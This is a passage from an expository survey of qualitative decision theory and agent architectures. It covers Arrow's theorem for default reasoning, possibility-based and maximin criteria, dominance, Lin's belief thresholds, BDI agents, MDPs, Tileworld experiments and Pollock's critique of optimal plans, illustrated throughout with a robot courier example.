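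Such an agent is often indecisive. If a hundred states are equally plausible and *f* does better in ninety-nine, the agent does not prefer *f*, because *g* does better in the remaining one. The agent can also be reckless. If that one state is slightly more plausible than each of the others, the agent prefers *g*, although *g* does worse in the other ninety-nine. Dubois and colleagues recognise both faults and attribute them to the same cause as the paradoxes of voting.

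### Arrow's theorem and default rules

The three traffic patterns behave like three voters, each of which ranks the routes by their outcomes, and the likelihood rule takes a majority vote. Majority votes can run in a circle, as the Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not confined to majority voting. With at least three candidates, no method of combining voters' rankings meets all of these conditions:

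- It produces a complete and transitive group ranking, whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's strict preferences always become the group's.

If states are treated as voters and acts as candidates, the third condition follows from ordinal invariance. An agent that meets the first three conditions must then rank acts by their outcomes in a single state, whatever their outcomes in the others. Dubois and colleagues avoid part of this result by letting the agent leave some acts unranked, which causes the indecision.

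Over a decade earlier, Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, had applied Arrow's theorem to programs that reason by default. These programs draw conclusions that usually hold and withdraw them when they learn of an exception. In a standard example, Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A common policy is to follow the rule about the more specific group, but here neither group is more specific. Doyle and Wellman treat each criterion for choosing what to believe as a voter, and each possible state of belief as a candidate. They ask whether a program could combine any set of criteria automatically.

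Doyle and Wellman prove that, under conditions close to Arrow's, no general method can combine every set of criteria for ranking belief states into a single ranking. This holds even if the criteria leave some pairs of belief states unranked, provided that the combined ranking covers every pair that at least one criterion covers. It also holds when the criteria are all default rules. They interpret the rule "assume R unless you believe not-R" as ranking believing R highest, believing not-R next, and having no belief about R last. With six rules of this form, they construct three belief states that the rules rank in all six possible orders, so default rules can disagree in every way that Arrow's proof requires.

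Only a fixed order of priority resolves every conflict while meeting their other conditions. The top criterion decides unless it ranks the options equally, in which case the next one decides, and so on. The courier that applied four rules in order worked this way. A criterion in such an order prevails even when all the criteria below it disagree, so no fixed order can reproduce a majority vote among three criteria. Anyone who adds a criterion has to place it in the order, which means foreseeing the conflicts it will cause.

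Giving each criterion authority over only some questions can fail too, as the economist Amartya Sen showed. Suppose a safety criterion decides between plans A and B and ranks A higher, while a punctuality criterion decides between C and D and ranks C higher. If every criterion also ranks B above C and D above A, then A is above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A, so every plan has another ranked above it.

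A program could instead decline to choose when its criteria conflict. Doyle and Wellman object with the example of a hungry donkey that prefers nearby food to distant food and apples to hay. If the hay is nearby and the apples are far away, a donkey that waits for the conflict to go away will starve. On the other hand, a parent who finds two children fighting, each blaming the other, shouldn't simply pick one to believe. Whether a reasoner should choose depends on how bad an error would be, and a ranking does not contain that information.

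Doyle and Wellman also consider trying to avoid the theorem by recording how strong the preferences are. A program could compare the strengths of preferences within one criterion or between criteria. Comparisons within criteria alone do not avoid the theorem, and comparisons between criteria alone still give methods that are almost dictatorial. With both, each criterion has a numerical scale, and a program can add up the weighted scores. Doyle and Wellman doubt that designers would accept the burden of assigning all these numbers, but think a program might learn useful ones from experience.

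### One scale for plausibility and value

A designer can compare likelihood with value without full numerical scales. In *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1995), Dubois and Prade put both on one ordered scale, so it is meaningful to say "this outcome is as good as that state is surprising". The scale needs only an order and a way to reverse that order.

Let the levels run from 0 to 4, and let *n*(*k*) = 4 − *k* reverse them. Write π(*s*) for the plausibility of state *s* and *u*(*f*(*s*)) for the value of the outcome of act *f* in that state. There are two ways to evaluate an act:

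Pessimistic: U⁻(*f*) = the minimum over all states of max(*n*(π(*s*)), *u*(*f*(*s*)))

Optimistic: U⁺(*f*) = the maximum over all states of min(π(*s*), *u*(*f*(*s*)))

An act has a high pessimistic value if every state in which it turns out badly is implausible. It has a high optimistic value if it turns out well in at least one plausible state.

In the courier example, "on time" has value 4, "late" 2 and "stranded" 0, and a clear road has plausibility 4. If a blocked road has plausibility 1, the pessimistic value of the short route is the lower of max(0, 4) = 4 and max(3, 0) = 3, which is 3. The long route has a value of 2, so the courier takes the short one. A higher plausibility for a blocked road can change this choice.

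| Plausibility of a blocked road | Short route, pessimistic | Long route, pessimistic | Short route, optimistic | Long route, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The pessimistic courier now avoids a disaster that is plausible enough, even though a clear road is more plausible. The optimistic courier takes the short route in every row.

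Someone still has to decide that "late" belongs at level 2, because the two original rankings don't determine this. The owner can decide by asking how plausible a blockage would have to be for the short route to be no better than a delivery that is certain to be late. The middle row of the table gives this owner's answer. The question is much like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, though the owner has fewer distinctions to make with five levels than with probabilities.

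The pessimistic formula also makes planning easier. To check whether a plan has a value of at least 3, a planner can ignore every state with a plausibility of 1 or less and test whether the plan leads to an outcome of value 3 or more in every other state. This test involves no averaging, so it can be done by a planner that already handles actions with several possible results.

Both formulas can rate two plans equally even when one is better. Suppose the courier can take a tow rope on the short route, so that it arrives late instead of stranded if the road is blocked. With the blockage at plausibility 1, the pessimistic value with the rope is the lower of 4 and max(3, 2), which is 3, the same as without it. The optimistic value is 4 either way. Yet carrying the rope never makes the outcome worse and sometimes makes it better. A designer can break such ties by checking separately whether one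 plan is at least as good in every state.

Pearl had earlier used a finer common scale in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993). He measured probabilities and utilities in powers of a very small number, ε. If a washed-out bridge has a probability of about ε and losing the robot has a utility of about −1/ε², the risk lowers expected utility by about 1/ε, far more than an ordinary delay would. The method therefore accounts for disasters that are bad enough to outweigh their low probability. It can't settle a choice like the one between 0.9 and 0.95, because they have the same order of magnitude.

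### Axioms for maximin

If every state is fully plausible, the pessimistic formula gives each act the value of its worst outcome, which is maximin. Brafman and Tennenholtz's work on qualitative decision criteria includes a representation theorem for this case. Their agent has a ranking of acts for each set of states it might consider possible, and these rankings fit maximin exactly when they meet two conditions. The first resembles transitivity and prevents comparisons between outcomes in different states from forming a circle. The second is closure under unions, which means that if the agent ranks *f* at least as high as *g* when it considers one set of states possible, and also when it considers another set possible, it must do so when it considers the union of the two sets possible.

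Closure under unions holds for maximin because an option's worst outcome across two sets combined is the worse of its worst outcomes in each. Expected utility maximisers can violate it when the sets overlap, though it sounds like something any sensible agent would satisfy. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely things has happened: a bridge has closed, a fair has opened or roadworks have begun. If the bridge has closed, the north road saves 30 minutes and the south road saves none. In the other two cases, the south road saves 20 minutes and the north road saves none. Let utility be the number of minutes saved.

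| What the courier still considers possible | North road, expected minutes saved | South road, expected minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge or fair | 15 | 10 |
| Bridge or roadworks | 15 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | 13⅓ |

The courier takes the north road in the first two situations and the south road in the third. The closed bridge counts in favour of the north road in each of the smaller sets, but only once in the larger one. No maximin agent would make these three choices, whatever utilities an observer assigned to it. An observer can therefore reject maximin from the three choices together, though not from a single one, without knowing anything about the courier's program.

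An observer can use such axioms to determine when an agent's choices can be modeled as maximin. The axioms give weaker support for recommending maximin, because they don't make it reasonable for a courier to stay in the depot whenever every road might conceivably be blocked.

### Dominance

Some choices don't require likelihoods. Act *f* dominates act *g* if *f* has an outcome at least as good in every state and a better one in at least one state. Taking the short route with a tow rope dominates taking it without one, if bringing the rope has no downside. *Nondeterministic Action and Dominance* (Thomason and Horty, 1996) uses this idea to build a foundation for qualitative decisions by planners whose actions can have more than one result.

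Dominance reasoning is safe by the standard of expected utility, because

EU(*f*) − EU(*g*) = Σ P(*s*) × [*u*(*f*(*s*)) − *u*(*g*(*s*))].

If *f* dominates *g*, none of the terms is negative, so the expected utility of *f* is at least as high as that of *g* for every probability function and every utility function that respects the ranking of outcomes. It is strictly higher if at least one state in which *f* does better has positive probability. A planner can discard *g* without knowing which of these functions is right.

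The dominance argument assumes that the agent's choice of act doesn't change the probabilities of the states. This assumption fails for the robot courier with the fragile parcel if the states are "the parcel stays intact" and "the parcel breaks". Driving fast seems to dominate because it has the better outcome in both states, but it makes a break more likely, which is why driving slowly has the higher expected utility. To apply dominance safely, the designer has to choose states that the robot doesn't influence, such as how well the parcel is packed. Driving fast breaks a badly packed parcel and driving slowly does not, so neither speed dominates.

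Wellman (1988) used dominance in SUDO-PLANNER, a program that analyses an example medical decision. The program uses qualitative relations instead of exact probabilities to prove that whole classes of plans are dominated, so it doesn't have to examine each plan in those classes. The remaining plans involve trade-offs, where doing better in one respect or state means doing worse in another. Wellman designed the program for objectives that a plan may achieve only partly or with some uncertainty, because a planner with all-or-nothing goals can't compare such plans.

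Dominance rules out some of the courier's plans, such as taking the long route with a pointless loop around the park. It doesn't rank the short route against the long one, because the short route is better when it is clear and worse when it is blocked.

### When ordinary beliefs are enough

People often ignore small risks and still choose well. Hanti Lin (2013), in *Foundations of Everyday Practical Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who reasons that today is Saturday, so the grocery store is open today but closed tomorrow, and therefore goes today. This shopper treats a belief as settled without being completely certain of it. Lin works out when choices of this kind agree with expected utility.

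The agent in this theory has a ranking of outcomes and a set of conditional beliefs of the form "if A, then B". It follows two rules:

- It prefers *f* to *g* if it believes that *f*'s outcome is better. It also does so if it believes that *f*'s outcome is better if the two outcomes differ in value at all, and it isn't sure that they don't.
- It is indifferent between *f* and *g* if it is sure that their outcomes are equally good.

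When neither rule applies, the two acts are unranked. Lin distinguishes this from indifference because an indifferent agent may pick either act, whereas the rules give no guidance on unranked acts. An agent facing unranked acts can calculate expected utilities instead, or choose arbitrarily to save time. The theory of Dubois and colleagues uses only strict preference, so it does not make this distinction.

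Lin's axioms are also strictly weaker than theirs, because they allow outcomes that the agent can't compare. A representation theorem connects these axioms to the two rules and to a standard logic of defaults called system P. In system P, an agent that believes "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" must also believe "if A, then B and C". This principle prevents the cycle among the three routes. If the courier believed that pattern 1 won't occur, that pattern 2 won't occur and that pattern 3 won't occur, it would have to believe that none of them will occur, which is a contradiction.

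To compare the rules with expected utility, let ΔU be the largest difference in utility between any two outcomes and δU the smallest difference between two outcomes that aren't equally good. Lin proves that all the agent's preferences and indifferences agree with expected utility if and only if three conditions hold. The utilities must match the ranking of outcomes. The agent must be sure of exactly the things that have probability 1. And whenever the agent believes "if A, then B" and isn't sure that A is false, the probability of B given A must satisfy

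P(B | A) > ΔU / (ΔU + δU).

Lin's threshold comes from a worst case. Suppose the agent believes that *f* does better than *g* if they differ. Then *f* gains at least δU if the belief is true and loses at most ΔU if it is false. Let P be the probability that the belief is true given that the acts differ. The gain outweighs the loss on average if P × δU is greater than (1 − P) × ΔU, and rearranging this gives the threshold.

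For the courier, the largest difference is 1, between "on time" and "stranded". The smallest depends on the owner.

| Utility of "late" | Smallest difference | Probability a belief must exceed | Can the courier believe the short route is clear at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.77 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

With "late" at 0.3 or 0.8, the courier can believe that the short route is clear and take it without calculating anything, but with "late" at 0.95 it must not hold that belief. The exact threshold in the last row is about 0.952, slightly above the 0.95 at which this choice changes, because Lin's condition has to cover every possible pair of acts. In one such pair, choosing the first act over the second gains only the difference between "late" and "on time" if the belief is true, and loses the difference between "on time" and "stranded" if it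 is false.

The same formula rules out the beliefs that would produce the cycle. With three outcomes of different value, the smallest difference is at most half of the largest, so the threshold is at least 2/3. The probability that North does better than Middle is exactly 2/3, which is not above the threshold, so the courier can't believe that North does better and has to leave the routes unranked.

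Finer distinctions between outcomes make the condition stricter. With 11 evenly spaced levels of value, each belief needs a probability above 10/11, and with 101 levels, above 100/101. Combining beliefs makes it stricter still, because the combined belief must also meet the threshold. Suppose a delivery depends on ten independent roads, each clear with probability 0.99. If the courier believes of each road that it is clear, system P requires it to believe that all ten are clear, but the probability of that is about 0.90, which is below even 10/11. A program that believes everything above a fixed probability can therefore violate system P. Lin's condition doesn't require the courier to believe everything above the threshold, so a designer can have it hold fewer beliefs.

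A designer can use the theorem without a number for every outcome and state. They only need an upper limit on the ratio of the largest difference to the smallest, and a lower limit on the probability of anything the robot believes. If the ratio is less than nine, the robot can safely act on beliefs with a probability of at least 0.9. For the owner of the spare parts the ratio is 20, so 0.9 is too low. The courier can still use its beliefs for choices where a probability above 0.95 is easy to reach, such as those that depend on whether the depot door will open. But to choose a route, it needs the probability of a blockage and the value of arriving late.

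## Belief-desire-intention agents and decision trees

Even if the courier robot has the probability of a blockage and the value of arriving late, it may not have time to redo the calculation at every junction. Traffic changes while it calculates, and new parcels come in while it drives. In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an agent with limited time needs intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to and does not reconsider at every step. AI researchers used this idea to build programs called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents.

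### Committing to a plan

As Rao and Georgeff (1991) explain in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Bratman gave intentions two roles of their own. Most philosophers had treated them as combinations of beliefs and desires. An intention creates new decision problems, since a courier that intends to deliver a parcel today has to decide how to do it. It also rules out conflicting options, so the courier doesn't have to consider spending the whole day at the charging station.

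Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) describes the dilemma that intentions are meant to solve. Under decision theory, an agent chooses again whenever circumstances change, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end. Choosing again takes time, during which the world may change further, but running to the end risks carrying out a plan that no longer works. An agent that stores its current plan as an intention can wait to reconsider until something important changes. This helps only if the agent can notice important changes much faster than it can make a new plan.

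Rao and Georgeff's BDI agent repeats this cycle:

1. Read the queue of new events and list the options they create.
2. Deliberate, and add the chosen options to the intentions.
3. Carry out an action if an intention calls for one now.
4. Add any new outside events to the queue.
5. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has achieved or that have become impossible.

Designers can make an agent's commitment to its intentions stronger or weaker. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intentions. A single-minded agent can drop an intention because of new beliefs, and an open-minded agent can also drop one because of new desires. If a customer no longer wants a parcel, an open-minded courier turns back, but a single-minded one keeps going as long as it believes it can deliver.

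Rao and Georgeff describe an air-traffic system called OASIS, then on trial at Sydney airport, that worked out a landing order from the wind, the required distance between aircraft and a cost function. It kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. Classical decision theory would require recalculating the order after every change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land as planned.

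Expected utility can also determine how long a commitment should last. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) treats deliberation as one more action the agent may take. The agent estimates how much better its next action would be if it deliberated first, subtracts the utility lost to the delay, and deliberates only if the result is positive. Suppose the delay from thinking again would lower the courier's utility by 0.01 and a better route would raise it by 0.3. Thinking again is worthwhile only if the chance of finding such a route is above 1 in 30. In the paper's experiments, agents that made this calculation did better than agents with a fixed policy on when to reconsider. However, the agents had to know how quickly their environment changed, which is the kind of probability a symbolic agent often lacks.

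### From a decision tree to possible worlds

Dastani and colleagues note that classical decision theory focuses on which decision is optimal, while BDI models describe how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions constrain its deliberation. Rao and Georgeff connected the two by dividing the contents of a decision tree among beliefs, desires and intentions.

A decision tree has decision nodes, where the agent chooses, chance nodes, where the environment settles something, and end points, each with a payoff. The transformation works as follows:

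1. Pick a chance event, such as whether the short route is clear, and make one copy of the tree for each way it may turn out. In each copy, remove the chance node and connect the branch before it to the branch that follows from that result.
2. Repeat until no chance nodes are left. Each copy now contains only choices and payoffs. It is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of the results it assumes.
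3. Store the probabilities of the worlds as the agent's beliefs.
4. Store the payoffs of the paths through each world as its desires.
5. Apply a decision rule to the original tree, and mark the chosen paths in each world as intentions.

If the same event appears at several chance nodes, it must have the same outcome at all of them within a copy. Otherwise, some worlds would contain a road that is both clear and blocked.

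For the courier, this again produces Savage's table, with worlds as columns and paths as rows. Maximising expected utility for the owner of the spare parts selects the long route in both worlds, while maximising it for the owner of the hot lunches selects the short route in both.

Rao and Georgeff use the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who is considering running for the Senate. Keeping his House seat, which is certain if he runs for it, is worth 200. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, and losing the Senate race is worth 100. He can also commission a poll before deciding. Running for the Senate has the higher expected value if his chance of winning is above one half, which it is after a favourable poll but not after an unfavourable one. If Phil maximises expected value, he therefore intends to take the poll, then run for the Senate if it is favourable and for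 the House if it isn't. Under maximin, he intends to run for the House whatever the poll finds.

Rao and Georgeff's version of maximin produces unconditional intentions because it follows only the worst branch at each chance node. This works for Phil but can give the courier a poor plan. Suppose the courier can first listen to a perfectly reliable traffic report. In the worst branch the short route is blocked, so the courier intends to listen and then take the long route. Unless it deliberates again after the report, it will take the long route even when it hears that the short one is clear.

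Rao and Georgeff prove that the agent in the possible-worlds model intends whatever plan the decision rule selects from the tree. This agent still has every number that expected utility theory needs. In *BDI Agents*, they then reduce the numbers to yes or no, so that the agent either believes, desires or intends something or doesn't. How this affects the courier depends on which worlds and outcomes still count after the reduction.

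| Worlds that the courier considers possible | Outcomes that it desires | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and blocked | On time or late | Long, because it leads to a desired outcome in both worlds |
| Clear and blocked | On time only | Neither route succeeds in both worlds |
| Clear only | On time or late | Either |
| Clear only | On time only | Short |

The first row gives the right route for the owner of the spare parts, and the last row for the owner of the hot lunches. But to pick the right row, a designer has to compare the chance of a clear road with the value of "late", a calculation the yes-or-no version leaves out. The courier also can't adjust when the odds change. If the chance of a clear road rises to 0.99, the owner of the spare parts should switch to the short route, but a courier that follows the first row still considers both worlds possible and takes the long one.

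Rao and Georgeff accepted this loss because they wanted a logic that could describe agents without good estimates of probabilities and payoffs, and how commitments change over time. The systems they built were even simpler, because logical proofs over possible worlds could take too long. They store facts about the present and a library of ready-made plans, each with a triggering event and a precondition. In OASIS, for example, an aircraft could often arrive on time by flying low at full speed, but the library contained only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. The designers built in the preference for saving fuel through their choice of plans, and the program did not represent it as a number.

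### Intentions and optimal policies

A decision tree covers a single decision problem, whereas a Markov decision process (MDP) can model an agent that keeps acting indefinitely. The solution to an MDP is a policy, which gives an action for every state. A BDI agent's plan is a sequence of actions towards an intended state, so it covers only the states that the agent expects to pass through. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) says that a plan obeys a policy if the two give the same action in each of those states. It proves four propositions about when plans and policies match.

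| | Environment | Assumptions about the BDI agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent knows its state, and every action has one possible result | It picks the intention with the highest reward, then the plan with the highest reward | Its plans obey the optimal policy |
| 2 | The agent knows its state, but actions may have several results | Its choices of intention and of plan both maximise expected utility | Its plans obey the optimal policy |
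| 3 | The agent has only a probability distribution over states | As in 2, with these distributions as the states | Its plans obey the optimal policy |
| 4 | The agent knows its state | It has a set of plans, in order of utility | An algorithm turns the plans into a policy that gives the same actions |

The first three also assume that the agent and the policy break ties in the same way.

The second and third propositions show that if both components of a BDI agent already maximise expected utility, the result agrees with an optimal policy. They don't show that a BDI agent with yes-or-no beliefs and desires ends up maximising expected utility.

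Simari and Parsons point out that an ordinary BDI agent doesn't meet this condition because it chooses what to achieve before working out how. Suppose the courier compares "on time", worth 1, with "late", worth 0.95. It adopts the intention to arrive on time, looks for a plan and finds the short route, which has an expected utility of only 0.9. To choose the right intention, it would have needed to know the plan's risks before it started planning.

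The fourth proposition works in the other direction. The algorithm gives each step of a plan a higher value than the step before, for example 1, 2 and 3, so that an agent seeking high values follows the plan. Value iteration, a standard method, then spreads these values to the remaining states, so an agent that strays from the plan can return to it. The proposition needs a further condition because a policy has only one action for each state. If one plan has the agent turn left at a junction and another has it turn right, no policy can match both unless the state also records which plan the agent is following.

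The values in this construction come from the plans, much as the utility function over histories assigned a 1 to whatever the agent was going to do. The fourth proposition therefore isn't evidence that a BDI agent has been maximising anything. It is more useful for giving an MDP solver a good starting point based on what the designer knows about the task.

Simari and Parsons describe their mappings as theoretical. Someone who already has an optimal policy can follow it instead of extracting intentions from it. Working out what a BDI agent would do in every possible state takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

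### The Tileworld experiments

These propositions don't determine which design performs better when computing an optimal policy takes too long. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004), Simari and Parsons compared the two designs in Tileworld, a simulated grid used to test agents. They simplified the original game so that the agent scores by moving onto a hole instead of pushing a tile into it. The agent can move in eight directions and sees the grid without error. Holes appear and disappear at random. The BDI agent plans a path to one hole at a time.

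An exact MDP solution specifies an action for every combination of agent position and hole arrangement. An *n* × *n* grid has *n*² positions and 2 to the power *n*² arrangements, so the number of states is their product.

| Grid | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4,608 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 5 × 5 | 838,860,800 |
| 6 × 6 | about 2.5 trillion |
| 7 × 7 | about 10¹⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | about 10³² |

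Simari and Parsons put the practical limit for an exact solution at a 4 × 4 grid, or perhaps 5 × 5. For larger grids, they used two kinds of approximation. The first includes only the nearest one, two or three holes. Using three reduces the 7 × 7 grid to just under a million states. The second combines the solutions of four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window that moves with the agent.

Each agent ran 20 times at each of several rates of change and was scored on the share of holes it reached before they disappeared. On the 7 × 7 grid, the best MDP approximation, which tracked three holes, outperformed the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could replan without losing any time. On the 20 × 20 grid, the BDI agent did far better than the MDP approximations when holes changed slowly, and never did worse, although it now had to pause to replan. At the fastest rates of change, the agents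 performed about equally well, because holes disappeared before any agent could reach them.

On the larger grid, the BDI agent could see every hole, while the moving window showed only three cells in each direction. Part of the BDI agent's advantage may have come from this extra information, but it could use the information because its planning method didn't need a table of every state. Simari and Parsons called their approximations crude and their work preliminary, and expected that better approximations might change the result for large grids. Nobody computed the optimal policy for either grid, so the experiments don't show how far any agent fell short of it.

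Even so, the reversal separates using expected utility to judge agents from building agents that try to maximize it. The Tileworld score is a reasonable utility for judging all the agents, and on the large grid the agent that did not try to approximate an optimal policy scored higher.

### Joint goals, priorities and values for plans

Some researchers left out probabilities and payoffs and asked what BDI-style agents could be said to maximise. In *What is a Joint Goal?* (2002), Dastani and van der Torre describe agents that have only rules. These are belief rules, such as "if the courier takes the long route, the parcel arrives", and desire rules, such as "if the parcel is a lunch, it arrives on time". To evaluate a decision, an agent applies its belief rules until nothing new follows. It then lists its unreached desires, which are the desire rules whose condition holds but whose conclusion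 does not follow.

Each agent ranks its desires by priority. To compare two decisions, it finds the most important desire that only one of them satisfies, and prefers that decision. The courier that followed four rules in order worked in much the same way.

Dastani and van der Torre prove a theorem about groups of these agents. They derive a set of joint goals from each decision that the group might make. The group's positive goals are the conclusions of the desires that the decision satisfies, and its negative goals are to avoid triggering the desires that the decision leaves untriggered. The theorem is that the group might make a given decision if and only if that decision achieves a set of joint goals derived in this way. They conclude that the group acts as if it were maximising achieved joint goals, whether its members cooperate or reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better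 by changing only its own decision.

One direction of the theorem is true by construction, because every decision achieves the goals derived from it. The other direction fails for equilibria, as the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma shows. Two agents can each help the other or refuse. Each has three desires: to get help without giving any, to get help, and not to be the only one who helps. In the only equilibrium, both refuse. The joint goals derived from this decision are that neither agent is the only one who helps. If both agents helped, they would achieve these goals and each would also get help, but this isn't an equilibrium. A group that maximised achieved joint goals would therefore help, unlike the agents in equilibrium.

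The theorem does hold when no alternative to the group's decision is better for every member, because any other decision that achieves the same joint goals is at least as good for everyone. Dastani and van der Torre acknowledge that several of their choices are ad hoc and consider their method more interesting than their formal results.

*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) also ranks goals by priority, but for a single agent whose situation changes. The agent goes down its list and adopts each goal as an intention if it is consistent with what the agent knows and with the intentions already adopted. In the paper's example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order, and knows that a PhD is incompatible with both of the others. It therefore intends to be rich and happy. The PhD stays on the list as an inactive goal, and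 becomes an intention if being rich turns out to be impossible.

Khan and Lespérance write that such an agent maximises its utility, but it has only an ordering of goals. If being rich becomes impossible, the agent pursues the PhD and gives up on being happy, even if the PhD is only slightly more important. The agent also recomputes its intentions at every step, so it doesn't save the time that was Bratman's reason for having intentions.

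Other researchers have added preferences to BDI programming languages, where several plans may achieve the same goal. Programmers often control the choice by listing the plans in order or by restricting when each one applies. *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* (Padgham and Singh, 2013) describes a program that can book a flight or a train. A programmer who wants it to choose the train for short trips may restrict the flight plan to trips over 500 kilometres. But then the program can't book a flight for a short trip when the trains are full.

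Padgham and Singh instead give each plan a number that depends on the situation. Flying is worth 5 by default, 7 with a highly rated airline and −10 during a volcanic ash warning. The train is worth 3 by default and 8 for trips under 500 kilometres. When several values apply, the programmer has to choose how to combine them. On a long trip with a highly rated airline during an ash warning, taking the maximum gives flying a value of 7, so the program books a flight. Adding the values gives −3, so it books a train.

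These numbers look like utilities, but they apply to plans, not outcomes, and they don't separate how likely a result is from how good it is. The −10 covers both the chance that ash will ground the flight and how bad that would be. If the chance changes, someone has to work out a new number. A programmer could use each plan's expected utility as its value, but would have to calculate it outside the language.

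CP-nets avoid these numbers. *Integrating CP-Nets in Reactive BDI Agents* (Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2019) uses CP-nets to order an agent's plans by preference before the agent runs, so that it doesn't have to reason about preferences while it acts. This is difficult when a preference depends on a choice the agent hasn't made yet. For example, someone may prefer not to pay online but, if they do pay online, prefer that the payment be for travel. The agent has to decide whether to travel before it decides how to pay, so the method works out in advance which later steps each plan will or may involve.

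In *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (2022), the same researchers apply CP-nets to goals that leave details open. Their example agent must order a meal from two soups, two main courses and two wines, which makes eight possible meals. By default, existing BDI languages typically pick the first meal that matches. With a CP-net, the agent picks a meal that no other meal outranks in its preferences. They report that none of the main BDI languages included preferences in an agent's specification at the time.

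### Does expected utility apply to plans?

Several of these methods assign a value to a whole plan. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that this is not a simple extension of decision theory, which ranks actions.

Pollock first argues that agents can't choose actions one at a time. Suppose a truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. It can carry both at once, but that might damage its springs. To put numbers on his example, say each load is worth 10, each trip subtracts 1, and the risk to the springs subtracts 4 on average. Taking both together is then worth 15, and taking the gold alone is worth 9. An agent that compares these single actions takes both together, even though two separate trips would be worth 18. Pollock concludes that the agent should choose between plans, and that an action is rational because it belongs to a rational plan.

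Pollock objects to the obvious next step, which is to adopt a plan if no competing plan has a higher expected utility. He argues that almost every plan has such a competitor, because one can add something to it. For the owner of the spare parts, the long route is worth 0.95 and the short route 0.9. If recharging afterwards adds 0.2, then "take the short route and recharge" is worth 1.1, more than the long route alone. But "take the long route and recharge" is worth 1.15, and adding another errand can improve on that. If this can continue indefinitely, no plan is optimal, and the agent cannot adopt any plan under this rule.

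The first argument works only against a narrow version of decision theory. In an MDP, the value of an action includes the value of what the agent can do afterwards. Taking the gold first is worth 18 because the agent can return for the silver, so the theory recommends it as a single action. Savage's acts can also be whole plans with any number of steps. Pollock is right, however, that the agent can't calculate the value of taking the gold without considering what it will do next.

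The second argument depends on comparing plans of different scope. Recharging adds 0.2 to either route, so the long route is still better if both plans include recharging. Allowing only plans for a single task would prevent the problem, but Pollock points out that this would exclude the plan with two trips, which combines two tasks. The alternative is to compare plans that cover everything the agent will do. Pollock calls these universal plans and accepts that they avoid the problem because nobody can extend them. If the courier works an eight-hour shift and can carry out only finitely many sequences of actions in that time, at least one of its plans for the shift must be optimal.

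Finding a universal plan is still a problem. Pollock calculates that an agent which distinguishes only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would need a plan covering 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations. The number of situations explodes here as it does in Tileworld. Pollock grants that a mail-delivery robot might manage with a universal plan, because it can ignore most features of the world, but he thinks a rover exploring an unknown planet could not.

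Yet one of Pollock's own examples shows that an agent can sometimes identify an optimal plan without examining every situation. Each of 300 blocks on a table has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove the block. The agent earns $100 for each block removed and pays $2 for each push. Half the blocks are likely to be greasy, and the arm always removes a clean block but removes a greasy one only 10% of the time. The agent has 300 chances to push a button and may pay $1 to look at the table between pushes. Pollock counts about 10¹⁸⁰ states, and none of the planning programs he surveyed could solve the problem, but people quickly see that they should push each button once and never look.

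A short calculation confirms this. The first push of any button succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it earns $53 on average after its cost. If the block is still there after a push, it must be greasy, so a second push succeeds with probability only 0.1. With 300 pushes and 300 blocks, the agent should never push the same button twice, and looking can't change that. Expected utility therefore shows that the plan is optimal without a calculation over most of the states.

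Pollock's alternative is to compare master plans. A master plan combines all the plans that the agent has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent adopts a new plan if adding it raises the expected value of the master plan. This accounts for interactions between the new plan and those already adopted. Recharging a battery, for example, is worth less if the agent already plans to replace the battery soon. According to Pollock, the agent should aim to find a good master plan and switch to better ones as it finds them, because there may be no best one, and a real agent couldn't find it if there were.

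Expected utility therefore still ranks plans in Pollock's theory, as long as the comparison includes everything else the agent has planned, but he drops the requirement to find the maximum. His agent resembles Bratman's in that it evaluates new plans in light of those it has already adopted, but it needs the probabilities and utilities that most BDI languages leave out. It also has to consider changing several plans at once. If its master plan is to carry the gold and silver together, leaving out either load makes the plan worse, and only replacing the single trip with two separate ones raises its value from 15 to 18.

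## Turning logical objectives into utilities and rewards

Programmers can give Pollock's agent the numbers it needs by extending a logical language so that programs state probabilities and utilities directly. Or they can write the objective as a logical formula and translate it into a reward, a number that a learning agent receives after each step.

### Logical languages with probabilities and utilities

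Golog is a robot programming language based on the situation calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions. A Golog program describes a task but can leave choices open, as in "load the parcel, take either route, hand the parcel over". DTGolog, which Boutilier and colleagues introduced in 2000, adds rewards for situations and probabilities for the results of actions. For each open choice, its interpreter picks the option with the highest expected total reward.

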